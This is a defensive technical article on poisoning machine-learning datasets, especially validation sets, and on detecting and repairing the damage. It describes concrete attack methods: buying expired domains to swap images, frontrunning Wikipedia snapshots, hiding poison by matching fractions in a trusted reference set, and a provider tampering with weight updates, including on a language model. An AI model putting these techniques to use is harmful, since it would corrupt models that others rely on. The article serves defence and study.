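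An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images, for $60. The share rose to between 0.02% and 0.79% for $1,000 in each of the ten datasets studied, and older datasets were easier to poison. The attacker can replace the images but cannot change their captions.

Carlini and colleagues studied training data, but a validation set drawn at random from the same download would contain the same share of altered images on average. In a set of 10,000, that is one image at 0.01% and 79 at 0.79%. If the published list marks which images belong to the validation set, the attacker can buy only the domains that host those images and alter far more of the set for the same money.

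The second attack in "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical", called frontrunning, targets datasets built from regular snapshots of a website. Wikipedia's editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the official snapshot copies articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit an article just before it is copied, and the false text stays in the dataset after editors remove it from the site. As of 2023, the researchers knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

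### Hashes, signatures and access

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single pixel produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly make another file with the same code. If the compilers of a dataset publish a hash for every image, users can reject any image that has changed since. This stops split-view poisoning. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. But users also reject images that a website has merely resized or saved in another format.

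Hashes don't stop frontrunning, because the maintainers compute them from pages that the attacker has already altered. To prevent this, the paper recommends taking the snapshot in random order, or holding new content back until moderators have had time to revert it. A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed. Developers should therefore check the samples before hashing them, and store the hashes where the people who edit the data can't change them. They also need to hash the labels and the list of samples in each split, since flipping a label leaves the image file unchanged.

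The US National Security Agency recommends similar measures in *AI Data Security* (2025), which it wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's alert *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced the guidance on 22 May 2025 for defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The table lists the most relevant recommendations. The right-hand column, which is not part of the guidance, shows how they apply to validation data.

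| What the guidance asks for | What a team could do with its validation set |
|---|---|
| Reliable sources, and a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how they changed | Record the source, date, annotator and split of every sample |
| Hashes to check data in storage and in transit | Recompute the hashes before every training run |
| A digital signature on the original data and on each revision, from whoever made the change | Have reviewers sign every label they correct |
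| Access controls that match the sensitivity of the data | Let training programs read the set but not write to it |
| Verification and a signature when data first arrive | Check samples before they enter the pool, and keep suspicious ones out |

The guidance also covers encryption, secure storage and deletion, trusted computing environments, privacy techniques and regular risk assessments. Its advice on signatures applies to datasets used in training and in later processes "that affect model parameters". Validation data affect the parameters only indirectly, through decisions such as when to stop training, so a team that reads this narrowly might leave its validation set unsigned. That would be a mistake. The guidance does list checking data integrity as a concern when developers verify and validate a model.

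A signature identifies who made a change, but an insider with permission to edit the data can sign a false label as easily as a correct one. Requiring a second person to approve every change helps, as does limiting how much any one source contributes. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), a paper on poisoned training images, repeats the advice that no single source should supply a large share of a training set, or even of one class. The same applies to validation data. If one annotator labels all ten wolves in a set of 1,000 animal photographs, that annotator can mislabel every wolf as a dog.

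### Drawing a fresh split

Developers can then remove duplicates between the training and validation sets, so that an attacker can't use copied training samples to prolong training. Comparing hashes finds exact copies but misses resized or recompressed ones, so developers also need to look for pairs of images with very similar late-layer features in a trained network. They should delete the validation copy of each pair. If the two copies have different labels, at least one label is wrong and someone should check both.

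Developers who use a public dataset with fixed splits can merge the splits and draw their own. Suppose the dataset has 9,000 training samples and 1,000 validation samples, and an attacker has altered ten of the validation samples. A random validation set of 1,000 will contain one of the ten on average, and fewer than five of them 99.8% of the time. To hide the same fall in validation loss, the loss on one altered sample would have to rise ten times as much as the loss on each of ten. The other nine or so end up in the training set, where they make up 0.1% of the data. The developers can no longer compare their validation scores directly with published ones, and a new split doesn't help if the attacker has altered the same share of the whole dataset.

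An insider could still draw many random splits and keep the one that favours a particular model. To prevent this, the team can publish a hash of the whole pool and then seed the random draw with a number that nobody on the team controls, such as the result of a later public lottery. Anyone with the pool can then repeat the draw and confirm the split.

### Building the trusted reference set

The trusted reference set should come from the same source as the genuine validation data, because otherwise the two sets will differ even without an attack. Developers can draw samples at random from that source, have at least two people label each one independently, and settle any disagreements before hashing the result. If possible, the labelers should not have worked on the validation set. Only a few people and one scoring program should have access to the reference set.

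Developers should avoid using the reference set for everyday decisions. If they repeatedly choose models by their score on it, they will favour models that happen to do well on those samples, and the scores will overstate how well the models perform on other data.

The number of trusted samples needed depends on the size of the change to detect. As shown earlier, a false plateau must hide the whole genuine fall in loss, Δ, so the change in loss on the validation set differs from the change on the reference set by about Δ. With n validation samples and m trusted ones, the standard error of that difference is

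standard error = σ × √(1/n + 1/m)

where σ is the standard deviation of the change in loss across genuine samples. If the alarm threshold is three standard errors, Δ has to be about 3.84 standard errors for the alarm to catch 80% of attacks. Solving for m gives

m = 1 / ((Δ / 3.84σ)² − 1/n)

The table uses σ = 0.3, the same guess as in earlier sections.

| Hidden fall in loss | Trusted samples needed with 1,000 validation samples | With 10,000 validation samples |
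|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 150 | 130 |
| 0.05 | 1,130 | 560 |
| 0.025 | No number is enough | 2,700 |
| 0.01 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

No number of trusted samples is enough if chance variation in the validation set alone is too large. The experts in Northcutt and colleagues' study took 67 seconds per image, and at that rate one person would need about 50 hours to check 2,700 images. Developers should measure σ on their own models, because halving it cuts the number of trusted samples needed to a quarter or less.

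### If the attacker reaches the reference set

The comparison fails if the attacker can alter the reference set too. Suppose the attacker controls a fraction ε of the validation set and a fraction ρ of the reference set, using the same kind of samples in both. If the loss changes by a on manipulated samples and by c on genuine ones, the changes on the two sets differ by

(ε − ρ) × (a − c)

The difference disappears when the fractions are equal. An attacker who controls ten of 1,000 validation samples therefore needs to control only five of 500 trusted samples to hide the attack completely.

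Other defences have the same weakness, because two-sample tests and several of the detectors for individual samples compare suspect data with trusted data. ASSET, for example, missed more poisoned images when its clean set contained even one of them. If a team also uses the reference set to repair decisions after an alarm, an attacker who has altered that set can influence the repair.

An attacker who can read the trusted set but not change it may also benefit. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, the defender used trusted samples to choose the strength of regularisation while the attacker poisoned the training set. The experiments used pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, each with 5,000 training samples and 500 trusted samples (1,000 trusted samples for CIFAR-10). The simulated attacker knew the trusted set and replaced up to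 1,750 training samples, or 35%.

Even so, when the defender chose the regularisation strength using the trusted set, the error rose only moderately as the attack grew stronger. It rose much more when the defender had chosen that strength by cross-validation on clean data before the attack. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* also explains that cross-validation on the poisoned data would lose this advantage because every split would contain poisoned samples.

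A larger trusted set didn't always lower the test error. For logistic regression with learned regularisation, a smaller set did better on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but a larger one did better on CIFAR-10. An attacker who can read the trusted set also benefits when it is larger. Keeping the set secret should remove that advantage, but these experiments didn't test secrecy or an attacker who alters the set.

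### Comparing the two loss curves

During training, the program can compute the loss on both sets after every epoch. At any one epoch, the two losses will differ a little by chance, so the useful quantity is how much the gap has changed since an earlier epoch s:

G = (V(t) − V(s)) − (R(t) − R(s))

Here V is the loss on the working validation set and R is the loss on the reference set. A large positive G suggests a false plateau. A large negative G suggests that manipulated samples are making the validation loss fall when it should not, which would prolong training.

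Suppose the validation set has 1,000 samples and the reference set 500. Between epochs 40 and 45, the validation loss goes from 0.412 to 0.413, so early stopping with a patience of five is about to end the run. Over the same epochs, the reference loss falls from 0.396 to 0.338. G is therefore 0.001 + 0.058 = 0.059. With σ = 0.3, the standard error is 0.0164 and the threshold of three standard errors is 0.049, so the program raises an alarm. With a reference set this small, a true hidden fall of 0.05 would trigger the alarm only about half the time.

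Developers should estimate σ from the reference set alone, because manipulated samples increase the spread of the losses. For a single manipulated sample among 1,000 to hide a fall of 0.025 in the mean loss, its own loss has to rise by about 25, which increases the standard deviation in the validation set from 0.3 to about 0.85. A threshold based on that figure would be almost three times as high, making the attack harder to detect.

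If changes in loss follow a bell curve, they will exceed three standard errors by chance in about 0.27% of checks. A program that checks every five epochs for 200 epochs makes 40 checks and could raise a false alarm in up to one run in ten. Checking only when a run is about to stop or cut its learning rate requires fewer checks. Even with one check per run, a grid of 180 models would produce a false alarm about half the time. Real changes in loss don't follow a bell curve as closely, so a permutation test on the recorded changes would give a more reliable threshold.

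If s is the epoch with the lowest validation loss, from which early stopping counts, that loss may be low partly by chance. The validation loss then tends to rise while the reference loss doesn't, which looks like a mild attack. Averaging both losses over a few neighbouring epochs reduces this effect.

### Attacks that leave the curves looking normal

A small gap between the curves is no evidence that the training data are clean. Huang and colleagues altered training images imperceptibly so that the finished network would misclassify one chosen image, for example labelling a particular bird as a dog. They trained three groups of 72 networks on CIFAR-10, with 0%, 0.5% and 5% of the training set poisoned. Validation accuracy levelled off at about 80% in all three groups, and the curves were indistinguishable. Misclassifying one image in 10,000 changes accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.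 Only the loss on the chosen bird separated the groups, and a defender doesn't know which image to watch.

He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, aimed for broader damage by altering training images to produce a model that performs normally on clean images but fails when images contain a little noise. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, a ResNet-18 network had 72% validation accuracy with or without the poison. Under one standard attack, however, poisoning reduced the average size of the smallest change that fooled the network from 0.28% to 0.09% of the image's own size.

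The attack that He and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in March 2026 sometimes lowers validation accuracy noticeably, although their abstract says the model functions normally during training and validation. On CIFAR-10, the validation accuracy of a VGG16 network fell from 89% to 75%. A team would notice this drop if it had an earlier clean run to compare with, but otherwise it might take 75% to be the best the network could do. Adding random noise to the validation images widened the gap, with an accuracy of 80% for the clean network and 45% for the poisoned one. Tracking accuracy on slightly noisy images could therefore reveal some attacks that don't show up in the ordinary validation curve.

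An attacker who runs the training can change the model without altering any data. In their paper on *OVIG*, a system for checking outsourced training, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated a dishonest provider that modified some of the weight updates to change the model's answers on ten chosen samples. With a ResNet-152 image classifier, the attack succeeded on all ten but barely changed the final accuracy (93.06%, compared with 93.14% after normal training) or loss (0.204, compared with 0.203). It also succeeded on all ten with a language model, Qwen3-4B, and accuracy was very slightly higher than in the normal run. These are final scores, so they don't show whether the accuracy and loss curves differed during training.

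All three attacks change how the model learns, whereas validation poisoning changes the measurement while the model learns from clean data. Comparing the two curves can help detect validation poisoning. Under the three attacks, both curves may be accurate and still look normal, because an average over ordinary samples is a poor way to detect a change that affects a few chosen inputs or appears only under noise.

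### Responding to an alarm

If the attacker has altered only validation data, the saved weights are still usable, and the developers can often repair the damage without starting again. They could proceed as follows:

1. Prevent the training program from ending the run, cutting the learning rate or deleting checkpoints.
2. Save a copy of the validation set as evidence and recompute its hashes. If they don't match the recorded ones, restore the recorded version and find out who made the change.
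3. If the hashes match, look for an innocent cause, such as a new camera, and inspect the samples whose loss changed most. An attacker may have altered the data before anyone computed the hashes.
4. Score the saved checkpoints on the trusted reference set and repeat the decision.

Scoring takes little compute because it doesn't update the weights. Scoring 200 checkpoints on 500 trusted samples takes 100,000 predictions, the same number as two passes through a training set of 50,000 samples. The remaining work depends on which decision the attacker influenced.

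| What happened | Repair | Further training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training ended too early | Resume from the last checkpoint | The epochs that the run missed |
| Training ran too long | Keep an earlier checkpoint | None |
| The learning rate fell too early | Return to the checkpoint before the cut and continue | All epochs since the cut |
| The wrong finished model won | Compare all candidates again | None, if every candidate finished its run properly |

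To resume a run, developers have to restore the weights, the learning rate, the order of the data, the state of the random number generator and, for many training methods, running averages of past updates. Su and colleagues keep this kind of information so that a verifier can repeat parts of a run. For a run of one million steps that trains 24.9 million weights, they calculate that saving every step would take 90.6 tebibytes (TiB), but saving every 2,000th step would take only 46.5 gibibytes (GiB). Developers can recreate the state at an unsaved step by repeating the training from the previous checkpoint, with small numerical differences if the hardware has changed.

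A small reference set can rule out bad checkpoints but may not identify the best one. If the per-sample difference in loss between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average difference over 500 trusted samples has a standard error of 0.013. A checkpoint that is worse by 0.05 is then very unlikely to score better, but one that is worse by 0.005 easily could, though choosing it would do little harm. The developers can also clean the validation set and use both sets together, then measure the final model on a test set they didn't use to choose the checkpoint.

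### When saved checkpoints are not enough

Many training programs save storage by keeping only the checkpoint with the best validation score. Under an attack, that is the checkpoint that scores best on the manipulated validation set. If the attack prolonged training, the program may have overwritten the better, earlier checkpoint, and the developers have to train again from the nearest surviving one. They can avoid this by keeping a checkpoint every few epochs, whatever its score.

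Rescoring also cannot recover candidates that nobody finished training. Successive halving drops candidates after a short trial, so the best model may exist only as a barely trained checkpoint. Other search methods use early scores to decide which settings to try next, and false scores can make them skip good settings. The developers can resume training any dropped candidates they still have, but they have to repeat the search from the first decision that relied on the manipulated samples.

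An attack is most serious when the attacker has also altered the training set, because the weights themselves are then compromised, possibly in every saved checkpoint. Repeating the selection on trusted data can remove some of the harm, but a backdoored candidate can still be selected on clean data, as happened in some of the SkillOpt runs. After an alarm, developers should find out whether the same person or source could change the training set. If so, the safest course is to retrain on the last version of the training data they can vouch for.

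When training is outsourced, developers also need to know whether the provider followed the agreed procedure. Su and colleagues' system repeats randomly chosen parts of the run and compares the resulting weight updates with the provider's. In the parts it repeated, it detected every attack they tried, and it required 14.3% more computation when a committee of five checked 5% of the run. It relies on most of the committee being honest and on a tolerance measured in advance. A successful check confirms that the provider followed the procedure and used the agreed data, but it doesn't detect poison in those data, because an honest repetition produces the same poisoned model.
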